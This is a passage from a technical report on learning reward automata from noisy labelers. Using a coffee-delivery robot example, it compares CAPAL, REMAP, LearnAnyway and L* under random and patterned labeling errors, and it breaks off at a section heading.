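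Chen and colleagues describe a run that shows the difference between these two repairs. The task is to recognize sequences of *a* and *b* with an even number of *a*'s. The labeler has an error rate of 10% and has misjudged the sequence *a*. CAPAL's first hypothesis has the right two states and the right transitions, but both states output "yes". The group for an odd number of *a*'s contains only *a*, so its vote is a single wrong answer. The equivalence query returns *a* as a counterexample, and the second hypothesis is correct.

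The disagreement rates in this run are multiples of 1/8 and 1/9, so the tests apparently used eight or nine endings, with a threshold of 0.3. At an error rate of 10%, two equivalent beginnings tested on eight endings would exceed that threshold about 16% of the time. The formula would require 26 endings even for this task, in which every ending separates the two states.

### What the proof covers

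Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL returns the correct automaton with high probability if the error rate is below 1/2 and equivalence queries are perfect. A hypothesis that passes a perfect equivalence query is correct by definition, so the proof only has to show that the algorithm stops. They argue that every counterexample either helps to separate two states or corrects the output of one, and that an automaton with n states allows a limited number of such steps.

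The theorem gives a number of equivalence queries proportional to n. The number of membership queries is on the order of

|Σ^I| · n²ρ + nL + m · |Σ^I| · nρ,

where ρ is the number of events needed to reach the most distant state, L is the length of the longest counterexample and m is the number of endings per test. If m is a constant, this is no worse than L*. However, m is constant only if every pair of states differs on a sizable share of the endings, and the coffee automaton doesn't satisfy that condition for random endings.

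The errors also have to be scattered. In *LLMs as Probabilistic Minimally Adequate Teachers for DFA Learning*, an earlier version of the work, Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2024) state that errors occur independently and with a constant probability for each new query. The later paper refers to an expected error rate, but its use of Hoeffding's inequality still requires the errors to be independent.

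The proof also requires an estimate of η that isn't too low, to avoid false verdicts of "different". An estimate that is too high causes the opposite mistake, treating different states as the same. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1 and the learner assumes 0.2. Its noise floor is then 32% instead of 18%. The expected disagreement between two different states is 18% plus 0.64g, which stays below 32% if g is under about 0.22. More random endings can't separate such states, because the average disagreement settles below the floor.

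CAPAL then relies on counterexamples to add more separating endings. In L*, one new separating ending is enough to split two states. But CAPAL's test averages over all its endings, so with 100 endings, a single separating one raises the disagreement by only about one percentage point. The proof reuses the reasoning from L* here without showing that the averaged test will split the states, so it is less secure for states that rarely differ.

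### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues say they used 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, taken from a textbook and two collections of text patterns. GPT-4o answered the membership queries using a short description of each language. The equivalence queries were exact. They compared CAPAL with L*, with TTT (a descendant of L* that needs fewer queries) and with LearnAnyway, the 1997 algorithm by Angluin and colleagues that uses counterexamples to correct stored answers. The table shows the share of automata that each algorithm learned exactly and the average number of calls to the language model.

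| How the model answered | Error rate | TTT | L* | LearnAnyway | CAPAL | Calls, LearnAnyway | Calls, CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 10.7% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 46.1 | 43.8 |
| After reasoning | 6.8% | 42.9% | 39.3% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| After reasoning and a check | 4.4% | 46.4% | 42.9% | 71.4% | 67.9% | 51.6 | 29.0 |
| After reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 57.1% | 53.6% | 71.4% | 82.1% | 51.8 | 29.1 |
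| By writing a program once | 1.3% | 75.0% | 67.8% | 78.6% | 92.8% | 1 | 1 |

With correct answers, all four algorithms learned every automaton. With wrong answers, CAPAL did best in every row except the one with reasoning and a check, where LearnAnyway learned 71.4% of the automata and CAPAL learned 67.9%. That row contradicts the paper's description of CAPAL as consistently as good as or better than the other algorithms.

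These differences probably come from a small number of automata. Allowing for rounding, every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 1/28, and most could not come from 200 automata with one run each. The 2024 version of the work used automata from 28 textbook exercises. If the table describes the same 28, LearnAnyway leads by one automaton in the third row, and CAPAL leads by three in the fourth. CAPAL's advantage over TTT and L* is more convincing because it appears in every row.

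The experiments also provide little evidence about how the same-state test performs under the conditions its guarantee covers. A single test with 104 endings needs up to 208 answers, while CAPAL made only about 29 calls per automaton with the better prompts. At an error rate of 4.4%, those 29 calls would include one or two wrong answers on average. Much of the correction probably came from the exact counterexamples.

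In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with a simulated labeler and raised its error rate from 0 to 20%. As the noise grew, CAPAL needed fewer membership queries than LearnAnyway, and the number of counterexamples stayed stable. Above an error rate of about 18%, RPNI-EDSM could be more efficient than CAPAL. RPNI-EDSM infers an automaton from a fixed set of labeled sequences by merging states.

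Sequences can also outvote each other when the learner fits an automaton to a fixed set of answers. The 2024 paper's algorithm switches to this method when a counterexample can't repair the hypothesis, or when too many counterexamples accumulate. It fits an automaton to a sample of all the stored answers, then replaces every stored membership answer with that automaton's output. This removes a wrong answer if the automaton follows the surrounding answers instead, but it can also overwrite a correct answer about a rare event if the automaton has missed the state behind that event.

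### Comparing with new partners

The rest of this section applies the idea to comparisons by combining the statistical results above with the structure of reward automata. Nobody appears to have published this argument as a theorem about learning reward automata from comparisons.

Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel studied sorting under pair-level persistent errors, with any error rate below 1/2, in *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2008). With high probability, their algorithm finds the order that contradicts the fewest answers, using on the order of N log N comparisons. The largest displacement from the true order is on the order of log N places, the limit that Geissmann and colleagues describe. The displacements of all N items add up to on the order of N, so the average item is only a constant number of places off.

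Their model has a strict order without ties, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a table full of sequences with equal outputs. But ties allow another method. Suppose the learner has a set of reference sequences with known output 1. A sequence with output 1 should tie with every reference, and a sequence with output 0 should be worse than all of them. Each reference forms a new pair with its own chance of error, so the majority over r references is as reliable as the majority over r independent repeats.

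For 500 sequences, η = 0.2 and a 5% chance of any mistake, the majority-vote formula gives 52 references per sequence, or 26,000 comparisons. Repeating REMAP's 657 comparisons took 34,821 answers by the same formula. Voting over references takes fewer answers here because the learner needs one verdict per sequence instead of one per comparison.

Finding 52 references is difficult because REMAP learns outputs for certain only from counterexamples, and the coffee run had just two, *cd* with output 1 and *xcd* with output 0. The learner could draw references from sequences it has already classified, even if some classifications are wrong. If 10% of the references actually have output 0, the chance of a misleading answer rises from 20% to 26%, and the vote needs 80 references instead of 52.

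The learner can also start without any references. It compares two sequences with the same third sequences and records only whether each answer is "equally good". If there are two possible outputs, the two sequences should get the same answer every time when their outputs match and different answers every time when they don't. This is the same-state test with g = 1, and with η = 0.2 it needs 82 third sequences for a 1% chance of error. Once the learner has sorted its sequences into two groups, it needs to know only one output in each group to determine the rest.

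If the labeler can't answer "equally good", voting requires many more references. With a Bradley-Terry labeler, distinguishing a tie from a reward gap of 1 took 382 repeats, so voting needs 382 different references. For a gap of 0.1, it needs more than 32,000, far more than a table of 500 sequences can supply. The table size limits the number of references but not the number of repeats, so pair-level persistent errors are hard to overcome when the rewards are close together.

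### Varying the endings

Comparing a sequence with new partners doesn't correct an error about the sequence itself, as the misjudged *dcd* showed. If the labeler misjudges 10% of 500 sequences, about 50 will still have the wrong output after 26,000 comparisons. The vote removes errors specific to pairs but leaves a table with some persistently wrong membership answers, the kind of error CAPAL is designed for. The learner then has to use other sequences that give evidence about the same state.

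The learner can run the same-state test more directly by asking the labeler to compare the two sequences with each other, without finding the output of each. To test whether *x* and *xc* lead to the same state, it adds the same ending to both and asks for a comparison, first of *xd* with *xcd*, then of *xcd* with *xccd*, and so on through the endings. If *x* and *xc* do lead to the same state, the right answer is always "equally good".

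Suppose first that only pair-level errors occur, with the labeler wrongly saying "equally good", or wrongly failing to say it, with probability η. Equivalent beginnings then receive a strict answer on a fraction η of the endings, and beginnings that lead to different states raise this fraction by g(1 − 2η). This increase has only one factor of 1 − 2η because each comparison is right or wrong as a whole. With η = 0.1, g = 0.5 and a 1% chance that the learner errs, the learner needs 67 comparisons. The version with membership queries needed two answers for each of 104 endings.

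If the errors are sequence-level instead, the labeler misjudges each sequence separately and the noise floor is again 2η(1 − η). The test then needs 104 comparisons, still half as many answers as membership queries need. States with g = 0.02 still require an impractical number of comparisons, about 41,000 for pair-level errors and 65,000 for sequence-level errors.

This test depends on the labeler being able to give a third answer, that the two sequences are equal. If the labeler must choose one, its answers for equivalent beginnings are random and split about evenly. Answers for beginnings that lead to different states can also split evenly, because one state may be better after some endings and the other better after the rest. A learner with such a labeler has to compare each sequence with reference sequences.

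New endings average out pair-level and sequence-level errors at the same time, so the learner doesn't have to remove the pair-level errors first. Suppose both error rates are 10% and g = 0.5. Removing the pair-level errors first, with 99% confidence that all 208 sequences in a test have the verdict the labeler's own judgment would give, takes 32 references for each sequence, or 6,656 comparisons, and leaves the sequence-level errors in place. If the learner instead asks for one direct comparison per ending, the gap shrinks to g(1 − 2 · 0.1)³, or about 0.26, and 162 comparisons are enough.

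Voting across endings works only while enough endings separate the states. "Coffee" and "delivered" differ only on endings made of *c*, so for that pair the learner soon has to return to references or find other beginnings that lead to the same two states. Errors on different endings also have to be independent. If the camera hides the pickup in every recording that begins with *dc*, then *dcd*, *dcdd* and *dcdc* all look like failures, and each adds another wrong vote about where *dc* leads.

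## What automaton results when the labeler's bias follows a pattern?

When the camera always hides the pickup after *dc*, the labeler's mistakes follow a rule. A finite-state machine can represent that rule as easily as the designer's, and a vote across endings will select the machine that includes the labeler's rule.

### Why a correct learner returns the wrong automaton

The argument has three premises.

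1. Some finite automaton B would give exactly the answers that the labeler gives.
2. The same labeler judges the hypotheses, so only B passes an equivalence query, and every counterexample shows a difference from B.
3. The learner is correct, meaning that with a perfect labeler for any automaton it returns that automaton.

It follows that the learner returns B. If another office had a designer who wanted B and a perfect labeler, that labeler would answer every question the same way as the biased one. The learner receives only the answers, so with the same random choices it would behave identically in both offices, and by the third premise it would return B in both.

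REMAP's guarantee covers every Moore machine with the permitted outputs, so this conclusion is already proven for comparisons with exact equivalence queries, as it is for L* with membership queries. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher (Technical Report)* (2026) defines Angluin's teacher as two functions, one for membership and one for equivalence, that refer to the same target language, and the definition does not include what the designer meant.

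No contradiction can appear, because all the answers come from B's ranking of sequences. Asking more questions doesn't help, because those answers also agree with B. If random samples replace the exact equivalence queries, the final automaton will probably disagree with the labeler on at most a fraction τ of random sequences. Its distance from the designer's automaton is then within τ of B's. If B is wrong on 4% of sequences and τ is 1%, the learned automaton is wrong on between 3% and 5%. A larger sample narrows this range around 4%.

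### Three labelers and their automata

Suppose the labeler overlooks any obstacle that the robot hits before it has coffee. The automaton that matches this labeler differs from the designer's in one transition, the one from "no coffee" after *x*.

| State | Output | Next state after *c* | Next state after *d* | Next state after *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0 | coffee | no coffee | **no coffee** |
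| coffee | 0 | coffee | delivered | failed |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | failed |
| failed | 0 | failed | failed | failed |

REMAP's run with this labeler looks just like a successful one. The counterexample *cd* leads to the same three-state hypothesis as before, in which hitting an obstacle always returns the robot to "no coffee". The labeler accepts that behavior for *xcd* but rejects it for *cxcd*, which the hypothesis scores 1. This counterexample makes the column *cd* separate *cx* from ε, and the automaton above passes the third equivalence query. The table contains 45 sequences, the same number as in the error-free run.

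An agent trained on this automaton drives through chairs on its way to the coffee machine whenever that is quicker, but avoids them on its way to the desk, so the error is visible only in the first half of the trip.

A labeler who ignores obstacles altogether produces a smaller machine. It has no failed state, since nothing the robot does can undo its progress.

| State | Output | Next state after *c* | Next state after *d* | Next state after *x* |
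|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0 | coffee | no coffee | no coffee |
| coffee | 0 | coffee | delivered | coffee |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | delivered |

Here the agent takes the fastest route for the whole trip and avoids an obstacle only if the collision slows it down.

A labeler with a short memory might notice a collision with an obstacle only if it is among the last two events. The matching automaton must track how recently the robot hit something, but only when that can still affect an output. Before the robot has coffee, one state is enough, because at least two more events must happen before a delivery. Once the robot has coffee, the automaton needs two states to record whether the last event was a collision. After the delivery, it needs three states to distinguish a collision one event ago, a collision two events ago and no recent collision. The automaton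 therefore has six states in total.

| State | Output | Next state after *c* | Next state after *d* | Next state after *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee (start) | 0 | coffee | no coffee | no coffee |
| coffee | 0 | coffee | delivered | coffee, just hit |
| coffee, just hit | 0 | coffee | delivered, hit before last | coffee, just hit |
| delivered | 1 | delivered | delivered | delivered, just hit |
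| delivered, just hit | 0 | delivered, hit before last | delivered, hit before last | delivered, just hit |
| delivered, hit before last | 0 | delivered | delivered | delivered, just hit |

An agent trained on this machine learns that a collision stops rewards only temporarily. If it hits a chair just before reaching the desk, it gets no reward on arrival (*cxd*), but it can leave and come back to collect one (*cxdd*). If it hits a chair after the delivery, it gets no reward for the collision or the next event. In the designer's automaton, either collision would end the rewards permanently.

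For a labeler who remembers the last k events, where k is at least 2, the same counting gives an automaton with 3k states, so a memory of ten events needs 30 states. As k grows, the labeler's answers get closer to the designer's, even though the automaton that reproduces them exceeds the designer's four states by more and more.

The next table shows how often each labeler is wrong on sequences drawn by the sampler from REMAP's tests. All three make only one kind of mistake, taking a failure for a success. If they misjudge a share e of sequences, they answer a comparison of two random sequences wrongly with probability 2e(1 − e). (All these figures are calculated from the running example.)

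| What the labeler overlooks | States | Misjudged sequences | Wrong comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacles before the coffee | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| Obstacles before the last two events | 6 | 14.9% | 25.3% |
| All obstacles | 3 | 33.7% | 44.7% |

The labeler who ignores all obstacles gets almost half of these comparisons wrong, and REMAP still finishes without a contradiction.

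### Where the premises can fail

The assumption that some automaton matches the labeler is stronger for comparisons than for yes/no questions. Any set of yes/no answers sorts the sequences into two consistent groups, but comparisons can fail to produce a ranking, as when a labeler calls any two outcomes equal if they differ by 0.15 or less. This habit is as regular as the three above, but no automaton reproduces the labeler's answers.

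A labeler can also have a consistent ranking that no finite automaton can express. Suppose the labeler forgives collisions as long as the robot has delivered coffee and visited the desk at least as often as it has hit something. Consider the beginnings *cx*, *cxx*, *cxxx* and so on. Adding *d* makes only the first a success, adding *dd* makes the first two successes, and each further *d* admits one more. Each beginning therefore has a different row, so the table needs infinitely many states. REMAP would never finish with exact equivalence queries, but with sampled ones it could stop at an automaton that approximates the bias. An automaton that stops counting once visits and collisions differ by ten needs at most 63 states and disagrees with this labeler on less than 1% of the sampler's sequences.

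Taking a majority vote over repeated answers tends to make a bias constant if the labeler shows it most of the time. Suppose the labeler misses early obstacles 70% of the time, independently each time a question is asked. No automaton can reproduce the individual answers, because they change when a question is repeated. But the majority answers match those of a labeler who always misses early obstacles.

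The premise that the labeler also judges the hypotheses fails when correct counterexamples come from another source, as Chen and colleagues assume for CAPAL. *CEDAR* (2026) uses CAPAL to learn automata for controlling agents that act on language instructions. It stores the first judgment of each sequence and reuses it whenever the same question comes up, but it takes its counterexamples from execution. What happens when the agent acts can therefore contradict a biased judgment.

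REMAP would fail visibly if someone other than the labeler supplied the counterexamples. Suppose the comparisons come from the labeler who overlooks early obstacles and the counterexamples come from the designer. Eventually the designer returns *xcd* with output 0. The labeler says that *xcd* is as good as *cd*, which has output 1, so the constraint solver finds no solution, which exposes the bias but does not correct it.

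A learner can also fail the correctness premise because its designer limited what it can represent. Some methods for learning reward machines take a maximum number of states as an input, including one by Toro Icarte and colleagues that *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* describes. A limit of four states would rule out the short-memory labeler's six-state machine, but not the machines for the other two biases, which have four and three states.

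### Why a penalty keeps the bias

The penalty objective accepts some violated answers to avoid extra states, so it discards wrong answers only if fitting them would take many extra states. A bias that follows a pattern takes few extra states to fit, so the learned automaton reproduces it.

Suppose the labeler who overlooks early obstacles compares each of the other 44 sequences in the coffee table with ε. The designer's automaton violates 11 of the answers, those for *xcd*, *xxcd*, *xcdd* and eight others. At an assumed error rate of 20% and a penalty of 1 per state, its total penalty is 4 + 11 · 1.39 = 19.2. The biased automaton redirects one transition, which accounts for all 11 answers. It also has four states and violates no answers, so its total penalty is 4.

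Unlike errors that follow a pattern, scattered errors usually can't be reproduced by a small machine. There are about 7.7 billion ways to choose which 11 of the 44 answers are wrong, but only about 268 million possible machines with four states, three events and two outputs. Each machine produces one set of answers, so four-state machines can reproduce fewer than one in 28 of these sets of errors. For the rest, the learner must either add states or accept violations.

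For the labeler who ignores all obstacles, the penalty on states favors the biased machine, which is smaller than the designer's automaton. Of the three labelers, only the one with a short memory has a bias that requires extra states. When the penalty on states is set by counting machines, as before, going from four states to six adds about 17. The designer's automaton violates 15 of this labeler's 44 answers, and the penalty for those violations totals 20.8, so the learner still chooses the biased machine.

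Asking about more sequences makes this worse, because the penalty for the biased automaton's two extra states is fixed, while the right automaton's violations grow with the number of answers. At an assumed error rate of 40%, 15 violations add a penalty of only 6.1, so the right automaton scores better than the biased one, but with 42 violations it scores worse.

### Random and structured noise in experiments

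*Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, which Igor Khmelnitsky and seven colleagues first published in 2022, compares scattered errors with errors that follow a rule. The 2024 journal version adds a fourth kind of noise and measurements of the learned automata's size.

The researchers generated hundreds of random automata with up to 50 or 60 states and between 3 and 20 events. They added noise to each one and had a variant of L* learn from the noisy answers. They replaced the equivalence queries with random samples of yes/no questions and checked each hypothesis against the same labeler's noisy answers. They limited each run to 250 rounds because the noisy answers may not match any finite automaton.

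The distance between two machines is the probability that they give different outputs for a random sequence of events, with an average length of 99. The gain is the noisy source's distance from the original automaton divided by the learned automaton's distance from the original. A gain above 1 means that learning removed more errors than it added.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues added noise in four ways.

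- Output noise reverses the answer for each sequence with probability p.
- Input noise replaces each event in the sequence with another one with probability p, and then returns the original automaton's answer for the altered sequence.
- Counter noise adds a number to a running total for each event, and answers yes to every sequence whose total is zero or less, in addition to those the original accepts.
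- Pathological noise concerns sequences that begin with three particular events in a row. The original rejects all of them, while the noisy source accepts each with probability 1/2.

The source always gives the same answer to a repeated question, so even the random kinds of noise produce what this report calls scattered persistent errors. The researchers leave noise that varies when a question is repeated to future work. Counter noise is the structured kind. It resembles the labeler who weighs desk visits against collisions, because both depend on an unlimited total, which in general no finite automaton can keep.

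| Noise | Source's distance from original | Learned automaton's distance from original | Learned automaton's distance from source | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% | 0.07 |
| Output | 0.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 0.11 |
| Output | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% | 0.75 |
| Output | 0.15% | 0.027% | 0.17% | 5.5 |
| Output | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% | 15.8 |
| Counter | 1.24% | 2.59% | 2.05% | 0.48 |
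| Counter | 0.25% | 0.40% | 0.26% | 0.62 |
| Counter | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.12% | 0.68 |
| Counter | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.72 |
| Counter | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.02% | 0.71 |

With output noise, the gain rises steeply once fewer than about one answer in 400 is wrong. Input noise has a similar threshold. The gain was 0.18 when the source was 4% away from the original and 39.5 when it was 0.08% away. With counter noise, the gain stays below 1 at every level.

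The paper's conclusion that the algorithm copes well with random noise is too generous. At an error rate of 1%, the learned automaton was wrong on 12.6% of sequences, so using the noisy source directly would have been far more accurate. Counter noise did much less damage at about the same error rate.

The sampled equivalence checks probably explain much of this. By the fortieth round, a check draws about 6,700 sequences. At an error rate of 0.1%, about seven of the answers will be wrong, so even the original automaton would almost certainly fail. The learner treats each failure as a real counterexample and adds a state, so scattered errors make the automaton larger. In the journal version, the learned automata averaged 67 states at an error rate of 0.1% and 183 at 1%, although the originals had between 20 and 60. Saving the automaton every ten rounds and returning the smallest one close to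 the final result cut the size by about a third at error rates of 0.15% and below, and hardly changed the gain. At 1%, it barely reduced the size.

The position of the threshold is uncertain. At an error rate of 0.25%, four sets of runs with similar settings gave average gains of 0.40, 0.59, 0.75 and 2.63. The gain also depends on sequence length. At an error rate of 0.1%, the gain was 8.9 for sequences averaging 99 events, but 2.3 for those averaging nine and 1.8 for those averaging 999. The researchers suggest that short sequences don't distinguish automata well and that long ones lead to overfitting.

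The counter results only partly support the argument about faithful learning. The learned automaton was closer to the noisy source than to the original at every level, as the argument would suggest. But it was hardly closer to the source than the original was, and in the noisiest group it was further away (2.05% against 1.24% for the original). The learner neither removed the bias nor reproduced it exactly, which is unsurprising because there may be no finite automaton that matches the source. A bias that a finite automaton can express would test the argument directly, although the proof already settles the outcome of that test for exact equivalence queries.

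For pathological noise, the researchers compared the learned automaton with the original and with a version of the original that accepts all the pathological sequences. They report that the learned automaton was closer to the original, with gains between 1.18 and 1.31. These figures need checking, because at least one of the average distances in each of the five groups must be wrong. In the group with the largest distances, the learned automaton is on average 0.29% from the original and 0.38% from the other version, which adds up to 0.67%, yet those two are 0.80% apart. The direct distance between two automata can't be longer than the distance through a third.

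### Why random noise has no automaton of its own

Khmelnitsky and colleagues support their distinction by proving that if output noise has any error rate strictly between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 no program can list the sequences for which the noisy source outputs yes.

To prove it, we fix any set of sequences and put all possible sequences in a list. The noisy source agrees with the fixed set on the first n sequences only if its errors fall in exactly the right places, which has probability at most max(p, 1 − p)^n. At p = 0.001, this is below 0.005% for n = 10,000, and it goes to zero as n grows. So the source matches any particular set with probability zero. Programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each lists one set, so we can add up these zero probabilities to show that the source matches the set listed by some program with probability zero.

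When a labeler's errors follow a simple enough rule, there can be an automaton B that reproduces the labeler's answers, errors included. If the errors are scattered, there is almost surely no such automaton, because a finite automaton is a very simple program, and the argument about faithful learning does not apply.

But the theorem doesn't explain when learning succeeds. It holds equally at error rates of 0.1% and 1%, where the gains were 15.8 and 0.07, and even at 50%, where the answers contain no information. It also concerns infinitely many answers, while a learner only sees a finite number, which some automaton can always reproduce. In practice, the size of that automaton matters more than whether a program could list the whole infinite set.

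For input noise, the theorem requires a further condition. The automaton must have an accepting state and a rejecting state, each in a part that no sequence of events can leave, and event sequences of equal length must be able to reach the two states. The coffee automaton doesn't meet this condition because its only inescapable state is "failed". In tests on automata with three events, the gain at the lowest noise levels averaged 11.1 for those that met the condition and 1.2 for those that didn't. If that difference holds more widely, tasks that one mistake can ruin permanently may benefit less from this kind of error removal.

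### From yes/no questions to comparisons

The experiments used yes/no questions about single sequences. Their results carry over to comparisons most directly if the labeler judges each sequence separately and then compares the two judgments. Such a labeler's comparisons form a consistent ranking however many sequences are misjudged, so REMAP meets no contradiction. With two outputs, REMAP fills its table with the same values that L* would get from those judgments. It should therefore add extra states for scattered errors and keep patterned errors in the learned automaton. This prediction is based on how REMAP works and appears not to have been tested.

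The numbers from the experiments are less likely to transfer. An error rate of 0.25% on sequences corresponds to about 0.5% on random comparisons. The learner in the experiments stores its answers in a tree instead of an observation table, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues leave open whether other variants of L* behave the same way. Their automata were random, and few people would watch recordings of 99 events. The results also don't cover pair-level errors, which may fit no ranking and can stop REMAP.

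Comparisons also allow a bias that yes/no questions can't express. Suppose the designer permits outputs of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 and values a cold delivery at 0.9, while the labeler values it at 0.5. Both rank hot above cold and cold above nothing, so the labeler answers every comparison correctly and REMAP finds the right states and transitions. But the labeler also supplies the output with each counterexample, so the learned automaton assigns 0.5 to cold deliveries. An agent would then prefer a 60% chance of a hot delivery to a certain cold one, while the designer would prefer the certain cold one.

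Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri define a weaker equivalence, under which two automata need only rank every pair of sequences the same way. The designer's automaton and the labeler's are equivalent in this sense, so no check based only on comparisons could tell them apart, even if the checker made no mistakes.

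## What can correct a labeler who is consistently wrong?

More questions of the same kind can't reveal a consistent bias, so the correction has to come from a source that doesn't share it, such as another labeler, a different form of question, or someone who can point to a wrongly scored sequence. A labeler who recognizes when they don't know can also abstain, which leaves an answer missing rather than wrong.

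### Restarting after a trusted counterexample

LearnAnyway, the 1997 algorithm by Angluin and colleagues, is a wrapper around an ordinary learner such as L*. It assumes that membership queries may get wrong answers but equivalence queries never do, so every counterexample reveals the correct output of one sequence. It stores these counterexamples separately from the labeler's answers. When L* queries a sequence, LearnAnyway answers from the counterexamples if the sequence is there and asks the labeler otherwise. When a new counterexample contradicts an earlier answer from the labeler, LearnAnyway discards everything except the counterexamples and restarts L*.

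Suppose the labeler is wrong only about *xcd*. The smallest automaton that agrees with all the answers has eight states instead of four, because it needs four extra states to recognize when the sequence so far is exactly ε, *x*, *xc* or *xcd*. In the worst case, L* builds this automaton. The equivalence query can then return only *xcd*, since the hypothesis is correct on every other sequence. LearnAnyway restarts with the correct output for *xcd*, and no wrong answers remain.

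The general proof follows the same steps. Between two restarts, all the answers L* has received are consistent with the true automaton plus a finite list of exceptions. These exceptions enlarge the automaton by only a polynomial amount, so L* either finds this larger automaton in polynomial time or first receives a counterexample that exposes a wrong answer. Each restart permanently removes at least one wrong answer, so k misjudged sequences cause at most k restarts. Angluin and colleagues state the limit as L + 1 runs of the learner, where L counts the lengths of the misjudged sequences as well as their number. For *xcd* alone, L is 4, so the stated limit is five runs, although two are enough.

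The extra work falls mainly on the trusted source. If the labeler misjudges 10% of the 500 sequences in a table, that source may have to supply about 50 corrections in addition to the usual counterexamples. Long counterexamples add to this work. Chen and colleagues object to LearnAnyway because the learner analyzes the counterexample to decide what to ask next, and the number of wrong answers it collects in the process can grow faster than the counterexample's length. A source that can choose among counterexamples should return the shortest one it knows.

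A patterned bias has no finite L, so the theorem sets no limit on the number of restarts. The labeler who overlooks early obstacles is wrong about 11 of the 45 sequences in the coffee table. If the trusted source happened to return exactly those 11, L* would have only correct outputs and would find the designer's automaton. But each correction covers only one sequence, and the source may return some other sequence with an early obstacle each time.

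*Learning with Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Bisht, Bshouty and Khoury, 2004) extended the theory from automata, which LearnAnyway had already covered, to any class of concepts that is closed under projection. This roughly means that fixing some of the inputs gives another concept in the class. If such a class is learnable in polynomial time from correct answers, it is still learnable in polynomial time when some membership answers are missing or wrong. The paper's algorithm can also handle errors in the equivalence queries, which LearnAnyway cannot. For both algorithms, the amount of error is finite.

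### Retracting a false "equally good"

In L*, a trusted output replaces the content of one cell. REMAP's table holds relations between sequences, so a correction there has wider effects.

In the previous section's contradiction, the labeler overlooks early obstacles and the designer returns *xcd* with output 0. When the learner sorts the new sequences, the labeler says that *xcd* is as good as *xcdc*, *xcdd* and *cd*, and better than *xc*.

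The last of these answers must be false, because *cd* has output 1. The answer about *xc* is also false, because *xc* would need an output below 0. The labeler was right that *xcd*, *xcdc* and *xcdd* are equally good, since all three are failures, but had the wrong reason. If the learner retracts the two false answers and keeps the true ones, *xcdc* and *xcdd* get the same output as *xcd*, which is 0, so one counterexample corrects three sequences.

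It would have corrected only one if the learner had happened to compare *xcdc* and *xcdd* with *cd* instead. Both would still count as deliveries after the retraction, and each would need its own trusted output.

A contradiction can involve several answers. If a chain of eight "equally good" answers connects *xcd* with *cd*, and their outputs differ, at least one answer is false, but the outputs don't show which. The learner can ask the trusted source for the output of the sequence in the middle, keep the half whose ends have different outputs, and repeat. After three questions, it has isolated a false answer.

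Because REMAP's mergers are permanent, a version that retracts answers would have to store every comparison and rebuild the classes after each retraction. It could also imitate LearnAnyway by writing trusted outputs directly into the table and leaving those sequences out of later sorts. If all errors are sequence-level and there are only two outputs, each contradiction would then remove one misjudged sequence, so the limit of k restarts should carry over. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody appears to have published such an algorithm or a proof.

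### A check that sometimes misses errors

CAPAL tolerates scattered errors by comparing beginnings over many endings, but it also depends on correct answers to equivalence queries. To test what happens when those answers are wrong, Chen and colleagues simulated a check that accepted a wrong hypothesis with a fixed probability between 0 and 10%, independently each time. They ran the test once with correct membership answers and once with 5% of them wrong.

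CAPAL typically learned the right automaton in 80 to 95% of runs, and the number of questions hardly changed. That success rate is about what the miss rate alone predicts. At a miss rate of 10%, a run that reaches one wrong hypothesis has a 90% chance of continuing past it, and a run that would reach two has an 81% chance of continuing past both.

Chen and colleagues then repeated each check up to four times and accepted a hypothesis only if all four attempts found no error. This cut the chance of accepting a given wrong hypothesis from 10% to 0.01%, and accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both settings. The number of checks increased somewhat, while the number of membership queries stayed about the same.

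Repeating the check works because the checker's misses are independent, which is also why a majority vote can correct random labeling errors. A checker who never notices early obstacles will miss the biased automaton's mistake on all four attempts. That checker could also have an average miss rate of 10%, if early obstacles account for one in ten of the mistakes they have to find. The average therefore doesn't show whether misses are independent, and Chen and colleagues tested only independent misses.

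### Who can supply the counterexamples?

When a reward expresses what a person wants, the obvious candidate for correcting the labeler is a person who compares the automaton with their own wishes. In practice, that person scores a random sample, so the check measures only agreement with the scorer.

The labeler who overlooks early obstacles disagrees with the designer on 4% of the sequences that REMAP's sampler draws. If this labeler scores a sample of 74, the size required for the first check at the 5% settings, the biased automaton always passes and the designer's automaton fails about 95% of the time. If the designer scores the same sample, the designer's automaton always passes and the biased one fails about 95% of the time. A larger sample doesn't help when the biased labeler scores it, because it makes the correct automaton more likely to fail.

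An independent scorer can check fewer sequences by drawing only from those that the biased automaton rewards. About 11% of the sampler's sequences earn a reward from this automaton, and 36% of those are really failures, so seven rewarded sequences have a 96% chance of including at least one of these failures. These figures are calculated from the running example. This method finds failures that the labeler took for successes, but it can't find the opposite mistake.

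Trained agents also reveal wrongly rewarded sequences more readily than sequences wrongly labeled as failures. If an agent trained on the biased automaton runs into a chair and still collects its reward, anyone watching can report the sequence as a counterexample. But if the labeler has wrongly called *dcd* a failure, the agent avoids visiting the desk first. Nobody sees anything odd, so the error goes unreported and *dcd* still earns no reward.

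A machine can also supply counterexamples. Chen and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a new city. A designer states the desired behavior in words, a language model judges example drives, and a driving simulator searches for drives that a candidate automaton scores wrongly. The simulator doesn't make the language model's random errors. It can record that the car crossed a line, but it needs a rule to determine whether crossing the line was wrong on that occasion. In the coffee task, the rule "any collision cancels the reward" would let a simulator catch all three biased labelers from the previous section. But that rule is a large part of the specification that the questions were meant to discover, and if the designer writes it incorrectly, the simulator will enforce the error.

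### Asking in another form

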